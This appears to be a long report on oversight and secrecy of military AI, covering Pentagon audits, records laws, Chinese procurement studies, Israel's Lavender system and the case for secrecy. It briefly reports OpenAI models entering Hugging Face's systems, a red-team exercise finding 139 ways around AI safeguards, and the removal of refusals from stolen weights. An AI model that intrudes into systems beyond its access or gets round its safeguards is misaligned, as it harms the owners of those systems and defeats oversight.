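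GAO surveyed only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if it had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The staffing figures are firmer because they describe the whole office. They show that the department had assigned very few people to a large task, but not that any particular weapon was unsafe.

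The principles are also not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the 2021 memo containing them was not a department instruction, although staff understood the principles to be important. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Project managers could reasonably infer that he cares more about meeting deadlines than following the memo.

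The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by October 22. Its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was being reorganised under the department's head of research and engineering.

An inspector general investigates an agency from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general has broad access to information, but the law lets the defense secretary stop an inquiry into sensitive plans or intelligence if he explains why to Congress. The DoD Inspector General (2024) reported on the Pentagon's AI office in November of that year, and the public version is redacted. According to the report, the Pentagon created the office by merging four organisations, and it began operating in February 2022. The office was about four years old and already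 going through another reorganisation when GAO found it short of staff.

### Weapons testers

If nobody can explain how a model works, tests are the best evidence of whether it is safe to use. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has overseen tests of weapons in realistic conditions for more than four decades. Its staff can see classified results that outsiders cannot.

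In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that his memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October. In November Congress paused layoffs across the government in a funding measure, and staff numbers partly recovered.

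GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee the 173 weapons programmes on its list. Staff had to take on more programmes, including some in fields they did not know. When work stopped on one support contract, they had trouble getting test data for about two months. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work. Some worried that the armed services would move programmes onto a faster purchasing route to avoid certain tests.

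Much of this evidence comes from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. But their complaints are consistent with the figures, and a person who oversees more weapons has less time for each. GAO did not separate weapons that use AI from the rest, so its findings don't show that the office missed a dangerous model. They do weaken the argument, made in reply to Deeks, that overseers can judge AI by its record, because fewer people are now checking that record. In June the office was still studying how many staff it needed.

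### Courts

Judges can order the government to produce classified documents and read them in private, but only after someone sues, and a person harmed by secret AI may never find out about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act because the journalists and lawyers who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. A person flagged by a secret AI model would face the same difficulty.

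Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation as a supply-chain risk revealed more than most lawsuits do, because the company had its own contracts and emails and had obviously been harmed. Few people affected by military AI are in that position.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and approves applications to spy on individuals for foreign intelligence before the surveillance begins. Deeks expects its judges to ask about any AI used to support an application, including its training data and error rate. Patel doubts that they would do so unprompted, but suggests that Congress could require the government to provide the information. She also proposes that the court review AI used under Section 702, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an order for each person. The programme had nearly 300,000 targets in 2024. The court already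 reviews the programme's general rules periodically, so it could examine a model during those reviews without taking on a new kind of case.

### Inventories and the 2024 memorandum

Overseers can ask better questions if they have a list of the systems in use. Executive Order 13960, issued in Trump's first term, required civilian agencies to compile such a list every year and publish the uses that were neither classified nor sensitive. FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports* describes a 2023 audit which found that only five of 20 agencies had given complete information about every use. Agencies had reported about 1,200 uses and made roughly 888 of them public. Even incomplete lists are helpful, because anyone could see the 375 uses NASA had published and ask about a particular one.

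The rules for these public inventories exempt national-security systems, so the public has no equivalent list for the military. When GAO chose contracts to study for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), its auditors began with public online inventories for civilian agencies, but for the Pentagon they had to work with officials to review a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. The report on responsible AI later counted more than 300 projects. Military use may have grown, or the two audits may have counted different things, and the public cannot tell which without the lists.

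President Biden partly filled this gap in October 2024 with a national-security memorandum on AI. It required agencies to make a yearly inventory of national-security systems with a "high impact" on rights and safety. The memorandum did not provide for publishing these inventories, but agency heads would at least have known what their own staff were using. AI oversight officials also had to write annual reports and publish unclassified versions as far as practicable.

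Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026 and directed national-security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The new memorandum also calls for systems to be reliable and controllable, and prohibits using AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship. It is unclear whether agencies still have to compile the inventories. The ban on unlawful surveillance does not replace them, because overseers cannot check whether a system is used lawfully if they don't know it exists.

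### Reporters and records requests

Reporters have no right to see classified material, but people with access to it sometimes talk to them. The press revealed Google's part in Project Maven and the use of Claude against Iran before officials confirmed anything. Patel notes that Deeks describes two cases in which public objections led agencies to change their AI plans. But leaks are an unreliable check because they depend on insiders who are unhappy and willing to take a risk, and readers usually cannot examine the documents.

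Reporting on the Pentagon has also become harder. In autumn 2025 the department set new conditions for press passes, and nearly every journalist with an office in the building left rather than accept them. In *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the Pentagon claimed the power to revoke a reporter's pass merely for requesting controlled unclassified information. *The New York Times* sued, and the case was still ongoing in summer 2026.

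Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Pentagon took more than 260 days on average to answer a complex request in 2025, over 30% longer than the year before. It granted fewer than 17% of requests in full. By the time it releases records about an AI model, the military may have already replaced that model.

Getting records from intelligence agencies is even harder. In April 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the National Security Agency (NSA) for studies and plans about the NSA's use of AI. The ACLU had to go to court even though its request was narrow enough to name the kinds of documents it wanted. The NSA collects foreign communications and is one of the government's most experienced users of AI. A 1959 law lets it withhold information about its activities even if the information isn't classified, which gives it an unusual advantage in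 such cases. It is unclear how much the ACLU has obtained.

### The proposal to exempt unclassified records

At the end of June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for a similar power over its own unclassified records. The proposal sets three conditions. The record must contain controlled unclassified information and also "national security information", which the proposal defines as information that needs protection and would reveal vulnerabilities that an enemy could use to cause serious disruption or damage. The defense secretary must also decide in writing that the harm from disclosure outweighs the public interest.

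The Reporters Committee points out that the secretary could satisfy all of these conditions himself. The proposal would let him designate information as controlled and as national security information, and he would then weigh the public interest. The exemption would also bind state and local governments that held copies of the records, whatever their own laws required.

The Pentagon can already classify information about military vulnerabilities, but classification has limits that the proposed exemption lacks. Officials may not classify records to hide embarrassment or violations of law, and they are expected to declassify records eventually. Judges can also review whether a record is properly classified, whereas under the exemption they might have little to examine beyond the secretary's signature. The Reporters Committee campaigns for access to records and could be expected to object, but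 its reading follows from the proposal's wording.

The Pentagon's proposal to withhold unclassified information responds to a reasonable concern that an enemy might piece together an AI system's weaknesses from unclassified maintenance logs and purchase orders. Congress could address this by exempting specific technical details from disclosure for a fixed period. But the proposal could also cover audit and oversight records, according to Common Dreams' *Congress Urged to Reject Pentagon Effort to 'Hide Unclassified Information'*. It could also let the Pentagon withhold much of what the public might learn about GenAI.mil, because military staff use that service for controlled unclassified information.

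CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* brought the proposal to wider attention in July, and more than 40 press-freedom, civil-rights and watchdog groups later asked members of the House Oversight Committee to reject it. The annual defence act would be the obvious place for such an exemption, but the act had not passed by December 3.

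### Proposals for classified oversight

Deeks proposes that Congress treat dangerous uses of AI somewhat like covert action, meaning secret operations that the government intends to be able to deny. The president must approve a covert action in writing and inform the congressional intelligence committees. Under a similar law for AI, the president would have to approve high-risk uses, and Congress would receive notice of certain decisions. She also proposes banning AI from the command and control of nuclear weapons and creating a joint congressional committee to develop expertise.

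A signature from a named official who had read about a system's known faults would at least settle who was responsible for its use, so nobody could later blame the algorithm. The committees would learn that the system existed, what it was for and perhaps how well it had done in tests. The public would learn nothing directly, and committee members would not be free to discuss what they had read.

Patel's main objection is that the use of AI is rarely a single event. A covert action usually has a beginning and a purpose that a president can approve, whereas a targeting system may run all day and make thousands of suggestions. Notifying the committees of each one would overwhelm them. If the government notified them only when it introduced the system, Congress might not learn when officers began to follow its suggestions without checking them. A workable law would probably require notice of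 any new system, important new use or serious error. Legislators would still have to define "important" and "serious", and agencies would have an incentive to read both words narrowly.

Auditors with security clearance could examine military and intelligence AI more closely. Deeks suggests an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch that can see classified information. Such a board could compare a system's error rate with what officials had told Congress, inspect the logs and interview the people who use it. It would need engineers as well as lawyers, and its members would be additional targets for espionage. Patel notes that the existing board has examined facial recognition at airports but would need far more resources to cover all national-security AI. The president it is supposed to check can also weaken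 it, as Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed its three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

Agencies also have chief AI officers, who already have access and would cost little extra. But they have to promote AI as well as ensure its safety, so they may be reluctant to criticise a project they helped to start. Patel considers separating the two jobs but warns that the safety officials might then be shut out of decisions. She also proposes that Congress have oversight staff report directly to its committees.

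The public would gain most from declassified summaries. Deeks wants the government to explain why it uses AI in military decisions, how it tests the systems and how it trains people not to trust them too readily. Patel fears these explanations could be boilerplate, and also wants summaries of the AI inventories. Congress set a good precedent for this when it required the government to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release. The published versions, though often redacted, have shown the public how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules.

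A summary could give the number of AI systems for each broad purpose, the number of serious errors and the number of weapons with waivers. An enemy would learn little from knowing that the Pentagon had granted two waivers in a year, but might learn a lot from the names of the weapons. Officials would have to spend time on each release, and some would remove more information than necessary. But Patel expects that internal overseers, who would have to help write the summaries, would have a stronger reason to demand information from their colleagues.

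Reporting waivers for autonomous weapons is the least expensive proposal, since the law already requires it, and adding a public count would cost only slightly more. The other proposals all require staff. In September 2026 three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were increasingly worried that agencies had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. The GAO findings support that concern and suggest that having enough staff to apply the existing principles would achieve more than writing another set. Patel recommends that Congress set minimum staffing levels by law. The Pentagon needs seven more people to fill its responsible-AI posts, and their cost would be trivial compared with the $1.14 trillion in the pending defence act.

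## What is known about state AI in China, Israel and Europe

Audits, lawsuits and reports to Congress have made a fair amount of information about American military AI public. People who study China's military AI instead read the notices in which its armed forces invite bids and announce contracts. Most of what the public knows about Israel's targeting systems comes from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists. Britain has a public register of government algorithms, and its Parliament can question ministers, but neither reveals much about how the armed forces use AI.

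### Military-civil fusion

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have long relied on state-owned weapons makers. Military-civil fusion is a strategy to bring the civilian and defence sectors closer together, partly by letting private firms and civilian universities compete for military contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, trace its origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged weapons makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. Chinese officials have used the name less in public in recent years, but their aims for the defence sector have stayed the same.

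The strategy makes some secrets harder to keep. The PLA can send a classified order to an established weapons maker, but it advertises its needs to reach software companies that have never worked for it. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, found some of these requests surprisingly specific, even on subjects the Chinese government usually keeps quiet about, and thought the detail was probably meant to reach commercial suppliers.

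### What the purchasing notices reveal

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied these notices since the start of the decade. In 2021 it examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, found among more than 66,000 records from 2020. About 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. CSET estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and published its raw data so that others could check the work.

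McFaul and colleagues used newer records, 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. An award notice names the winner of a contract and usually gives the price. To decide which notices concerned AI, the researchers searched the titles for keywords and used an OpenAI model to classify each notice. If the two methods disagreed, a person decided. The researchers then looked up the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

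State-owned weapons makers still won the largest contracts, worth $747,340 on average. But 243 of the 338 organisations were companies that reported no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions, at an average of $170,048. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a decision-support system. But it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with close links to the state, until a sale in 2021, and iFlytek executives were reportedly still the ultimate beneficiaries afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that many of the 243 companies almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

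The spending figures are much less reliable than the supplier figures. The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, or roughly a sixth of CSET's earlier annual estimate. The difference doesn't show that spending fell, because the newer figure is a sum of published prices, while the older one was an estimate of all AI spending, including contracts outsiders couldn't see. The trend is a little clearer. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of about 20%, although the study gives 16%.

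Award notices give little detail about what the PLA is buying, so Probasco and colleagues studied requests for proposals, which describe the product and invite bids. They collected more than 9,000 from the same two years, translated them with a language model and read a large subset themselves. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others wanted to make and detect deepfakes, find American ships and submarines, or recover deleted data from phones. Budgets were usually small and deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

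The studies miss the most secret work. They contain no classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system. McFaul and colleagues add that a company that does well on a public contract may later win others by private invitation. A supplier could therefore disappear from the public record just as its work becomes important. Requests are also good evidence of demand, but they don't show whether the products arrived. For example, The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports on a review of more than 3,800 tenders from 2019 to 2025, in which PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times. Nearly half of these requests were for two Nvidia chips that the United States restricts.

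The studies are also getting harder to check. The requests that Probasco and colleagues read are no longer online, and they left out citations to individual documents because the material is sensitive, so readers have to contact them to ask about a source. When Reuters investigated Chinese military AI in October 2025, it could not verify all the tenders that another research group had seen. Chinese officials can stop publishing procurement notices at any time, and foreign researchers give them a reason to do so by publicising the notices.

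### Patents, papers and the military press

Reuters examined tenders and hundreds of patents and research papers. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify this, and the researchers had an interest in reporting an impressive result. Reuters also could not establish whether all the products in the documents existed, since people can patent things they never build.

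Criticism in Chinese military journals is more credible, because researchers gain little by admitting problems. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes papers in which defence researchers found that a compact DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other researchers complained of small tests and results that were hard to reproduce. These papers are among the few public sources on how well AI works for the PLA, but they cover research and trials, and outsiders cannot tell whether the systems soldiers use have the same faults.

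The PLA's own newspaper has long said that AI will not replace commanders, though it is better evidence of official doctrine than of practice. Lim (2026) argues in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that this assurance may no longer hold.

### Open weights and military use

DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of their main models, so outsiders can test these models freely. The American think tank CNAS (2026) assessed systems from seven leading Chinese developers and concluded that they could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations.

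DeepSeek has also been fairly open about some of its training. Its technical report on V3, a model from December 2024, gave the number of weights, the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time, which would have cost about $5.6 million to rent. OpenAI had refused to give comparable figures for GPT-4. But DeepSeek did not list the sources of its text or include the cost of earlier research, and nobody can recover this information by inspecting the weights.

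American officials accuse some Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, a report by two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives said that developers had used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. The chairmen are not neutral, since they want to ban Chinese models from federal systems. A developer could respond to the accusation by publishing its training data, but open weights alone cannot settle whether it used distillation.

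Published weights reveal even less about military use. Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* says the researchers have since reviewed requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered Reuters's questions about military use.

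The developers may be silent to conceal close cooperation with the military, or they may know little about how it uses their models, since a military contractor can download a model and install it on a closed network without telling the developer. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders do not prove that the company provided any support, because they show only that the PLA wanted products built on its models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, also wrote in a letter about Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek that DeepSeek's technology is now part of PLA systems.

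Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent foreigners from using it for military purposes. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army does not advertise contracts for targeting software. Two small Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed most of what outsiders know about two of its systems. In November 2023 they described Habsora, or the Gospel, which suggests buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024 they published an investigation of Lavender, which marks individual people.

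The article on Lavender relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises what they said. In the first weeks of the Gaza war, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza whom it linked to Hamas or a smaller militant group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". An internal assessment reportedly found that about one in ten identifications was wrong, which would be some 3,700 people. Two of the officers said early rules allowed a strike on a junior fighter even if the army expected it to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

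In the September 2026 interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, explain how Lavender probably works. It gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to a militant group or be close to one. The army sets a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target. If officers lower the threshold, they get more targets but weaker evidence against each. The developers start with data on known militants and have the software look for people who resemble them. They have no confirmed list of people who are not militants, so errors are hard to measure unless someone checks a sample of the results by hand.

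The army replied in June 2024 that Lavender was a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and that being listed in it was not enough to make someone a lawful target. It described the Gospel as a tool that directed analysts towards possible targets, which they had to investigate independently before an authorised officer could approve a strike. The army therefore confirmed that both systems existed and roughly what they were for. It disputed reports of how people used them, but gave no figures of its own for errors or for the time spent on each target.

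Both accounts could be partly true, since a rule may require an independent check that hurried officers complete in 20 seconds. If the army kept logs of approval times, it could test the claim by releasing them. Without such records, the public has to weigh the testimony of six officers against the army's account, and both sides have reasons to shape what they say. The officers' testimony is stronger evidence than a typical anonymous tip because it is detailed and partly self-incriminating, but it does not establish what was normal across the army.

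### What later reporting added

Some later work corroborates accounts of the conditions in which the army used the software more than accounts of the software itself. According to Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026), the *New York Times* found that officers could at first risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike and 500 a day, and that the army dropped the daily limit within days. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises testimony from former intelligence staff that *Haaretz* published in October 2026. They said the army had brought in reservists with no intelligence experience to look for targets, and had marked people who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. Their testimony supports the claim that human checks were weak, but also suggests that people would have chosen many bad targets without any AI.

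Some other contributions are not fully independent of the original reporting. Woodcock and Rehak drew on journalists' findings, so their paper is not independent confirmation of them. *Naza*, a 2026 documentary in which Israeli soldiers describe the army's methods, is partly the work of Yuval Abraham, who also wrote the original article on Lavender. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch used a separate source, Israeli military publications, and found methods that could link people to armed groups because they shared a chat group or often changed phones or addresses, as displaced people tend to do. It cautioned that it did not have full access to Lavender's inputs.

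Some claims have also grown as people repeated them. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, an account of a more recent +972 investigation by Turkey's state broadcaster that is hostile to Israel, presents one officer's figure of 20 seconds as the army's average. In March 2026, after Israel bombed a place called Police Park in Tehran, the analyst Trita Parsi suggested that AI had mistaken it for a police site and nobody had checked. He may be right, but he inferred this from the park's name. TRT Haber also relays a more important allegation from +972, that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone killed after the system had marked them. If so, the army's records could not reveal the system's mistakes.

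### Microsoft's reviews

Microsoft supplied cloud computing and AI services to Israel's defence ministry, so it had evidence independent of soldiers' memories. In May 2025 it said a review had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft began another review, in which it examined its own business records, such as accounts and emails, but did not read the customer's data. On September 25 it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It disabled some services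 for one military unit.

The company had therefore missed something in May that it partly confirmed in September, after reporters told it where to look. Its findings concerned mass surveillance and did not establish how Lavender worked or whether the recordings had led to particular strikes. They were still useful because a supplier had confirmed part of the story at some cost to its business. Anthropic could not have confirmed similar reports about the use of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

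### Britain and Europe

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, including what each tool is for, what data it uses and how staff take part in the decision. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025.

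The standard lets departments withhold information to protect national security. If a department lists no tool of a given kind, readers therefore cannot tell whether it has none, has not filled in the form or is relying on the exemption. The register is useful for questions about welfare or policing algorithms, but it contains little about the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

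Parliament has obtained more information through an inquiry. In 2023 a House of Lords committee examined AI in weapons, taking evidence from ministers, officers and outside experts and publishing most of it. The Ministry of Defence told the committee that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But the ministry had not adopted a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined to do so when the committee asked for one in its December report. Without a definition, the ministry's assurance is hard to test, because officials can decide which weapons it covers. The inquiry mainly revealed policy, and the public still has no list of the AI systems that British forces use.

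In Germany, by contrast, the government can answer part of a parliament member's written question in public and deposit the classified remainder in a secure office. Members may read it there but not repeat it.

### Are democracies more open about military AI?

Americans, Britons and Israelis have a legal right to request government records and challenge a refusal, although Britain and Israel largely exclude their intelligence services. Chinese citizens, by contrast, have no realistic way to force the People's Liberation Army to explain a targeting system. China's disclosure rules exclude state secrets, and a 2024 revision of its secrecy law extended protection to "work secrets", a looser category of information that officials consider harmful to release.

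The difference in practice is smaller. American officials have confirmed the use of AI against Iran without saying what it did. Reuters got no answer from China's defence ministry, but the Pentagon also declined to comment on the PLA's use of AI. Democracies stand out more for the disclosures they fail to prevent. The Israeli army felt obliged to explain Lavender only after Israeli officers had spoken to journalists and the journalists had published descriptions of it.

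In *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases*, Konaev, Fedasiuk and colleagues (2023) compared AI contracts that the two countries' armies, navies and air forces published between April and November 2020. They found 300 American contracts and 119 Chinese ones. Autonomous vehicles made up about 35% of the American contracts and 38% of the Chinese ones, and intelligence and surveillance made up 13% and 17%. They warned against comparing the totals because the two purchasing systems differ so much, and thought that both countries probably awarded their most expensive and important contracts in secret. The evidence on purchases therefore does not show that the United States is clearly more open than China.

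| Country | Main public evidence on military AI | What it mostly shows |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Audits, court records, leaks | Weak oversight, disputed uses, some errors |
| Israel | Officers' testimony, the army's reply | How people used two targeting systems |
| Britain | Evidence to Parliament | Policy |
| China | Purchasing notices, patents, military journals | What the PLA wants to buy, and some faults in trials |

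Far more is publicly known about errors and abuse in democracies' AI programs than in China's. Outsiders have a reported error rate for Israel's Lavender and an American audit of ten AI projects, but nothing similar for any system the PLA has in use. This is probably because Chinese officers cannot safely describe mistakes to a reporter, rather than because Chinese military AI is safer than American, Israeli or European systems.

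## The national-security case for secrecy

An army that publishes its AI systems' error rates shows its enemies where the systems fail, and it gets nothing back from a rival that publishes no such figures. Officials and companies often rely on this asymmetry when they defend secrecy, though they seldom set out a complete argument. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI gives a state large military or intelligence advantages, or enables smaller groups to cause mass harm.
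2. Disclosing a particular piece of information would help adversaries more than it would help defenders and citizens.
3. Secrecy keeps the information from those adversaries, at least for long enough to matter.
4. Other means, such as oversight by people with clearance, can hold the secret-keepers to account.

If all four premises are true of a piece of information, whoever holds it should keep it secret. Each piece needs to be judged separately, because the second and third premises may be true of a model's weights but false of its test scores.

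### Who holds the premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to defending all four premises in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. He argued that the first country to build AI far more capable than humans would gain a decisive military advantage. He thought the leading companies guarded their model weights and research so badly that China would obtain both, and he expected the US government to bring the work into a national project by 2027 or 2028. He preferred the government's chain of command and constitutional checks to the judgment of a company's chief executive. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. Its recommendation relied on the first premise and dealt with funding and contracts rather than secrecy.

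The first premise has the widest support. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of the signatories sell AI or protection against it, so they may benefit from alarm, but test results support their warning. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, security expert Bruce Schneier notes that Claude Mythos turned weaknesses in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship produced two.

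Companies mostly invoke the second premise to protect their own work, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish did when he defended the redactions in METR's report. Few people claim that the third premise is true today. Acharya and Delaney write in AI Frontiers that secrecy about internal models is worthwhile but that companies cannot yet maintain it. They want the government to warn companies about foreign spies' methods, stage practice attacks on them and perhaps require clearances for key staff. Ashley Deeks holds only a weak version of the fourth premise because she considers existing classified oversight inadequate.

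### How much disclosure helps each side

The second premise is most convincing for the weights of a highly capable model. A thief who copies them can train away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Open weights do benefit researchers, who can study a model's internal workings and adapt it cheaply. For weaker models this benefit probably outweighs the danger, but the danger grows as models get better at hacking. Citizens do not need the weights to judge how a company behaves.

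A training method may be even more valuable to a rival, who can apply it to every later model. Most such methods would mean little to the public. The case for hiding methods that make models safer is weaker, but a single method often improves both safety and ability. For example, researchers developed training on human ratings partly as safety work, but it also turned erratic text generators into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

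If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, attackers can exploit a published description before users install a fix. Security researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model, took a similar approach. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the project uncovered more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks. Schneier approves of the principle but objects that too few organisations had access at first. The first 50 or so were mostly makers of widely used software, which left out many people who understand medical devices or industrial controls. An attacker with that expertise could use a similar model against systems that Anthropic's engineers do not know how to check.

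Test scores are much safer to publish, because a rival can learn from them that an attack is possible but not how to carry it out. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, while initially limiting the most powerful of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Schneier complains that Anthropic published too few such figures about Mythos. Anthropic reported that contractors had agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model reported flaws in sound code. A hospital could use that false-alarm rate to decide how urgently to act, and an attacker would gain almost nothing from it.

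Publishing detailed test results can be dangerous. In October 2024, researchers in a US government exercise found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, and a full list would have helped people misuse those systems. But according to a WIRED report cited in The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, officials withheld the whole study to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. They could have published the totals and the types of failure while keeping the exact prompts secret.

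An account of a safety incident helps an adversary only while the weakness behind it remains. Other developers can use the account to look for the same problem, as Anthropic did in July after OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the intrusion. That admission embarrassed the company but gave attackers no new method.

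The case for secrecy is weakest for rules about how officials may use AI. The Pentagon has published its policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 without any obvious benefit to its enemies. Exact tactical limits are an exception. If a targeting system ignored every vehicle within 50 metres of a hospital, an enemy who knew the figure would park there. Citizens can judge a rule about who must approve a strike without knowing that distance. It is less clear whether the classified benchmark for testing frontier models is more like a rule for officials or a tactical limit.

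### Secret cryptography before AI

Cryptography is a good test of the argument because governments have hidden discoveries in the field for decades, and historians now know how long some of those secrets lasted. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, worked out that this step might be unnecessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

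GCHQ kept all of this secret and apparently made little use of it. American academics then reached the same ideas independently, and their work provided the encryption that made online shopping possible. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their ideas in 1976, and a year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman produced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ had that method about four years earlier but did not reveal its work until 1997.

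The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to restrain research on cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned an engineers' professional society that publishing papers on the subject might violate arms-export rules. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors, including George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, who could have gone to prison for discussing his invention. It withdrew both orders after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then argued publicly for limits on publication, and in the early 1980s some researchers agreed to submit papers voluntarily for the agency's review.

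While designing the cipher that became a US standard in 1977, IBM's researchers discovered a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, did not publish the attack. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, explained that disclosure would have weakened the American advantage over other countries. Secrecy worked for about 16 years, and users of the standard were protected without knowing it. But designers of other ciphers did not know to defend against the attack, and because IBM would not explain its choices, critics suspected for years that the NSA had planted a weakness in the standard.

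### The cryptography findings of 2026

Much of the internet still relies on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Nobody has built such a computer, but in 2024 the US standards institute, NIST, published three post-quantum standards to replace these methods. Two of the standards depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

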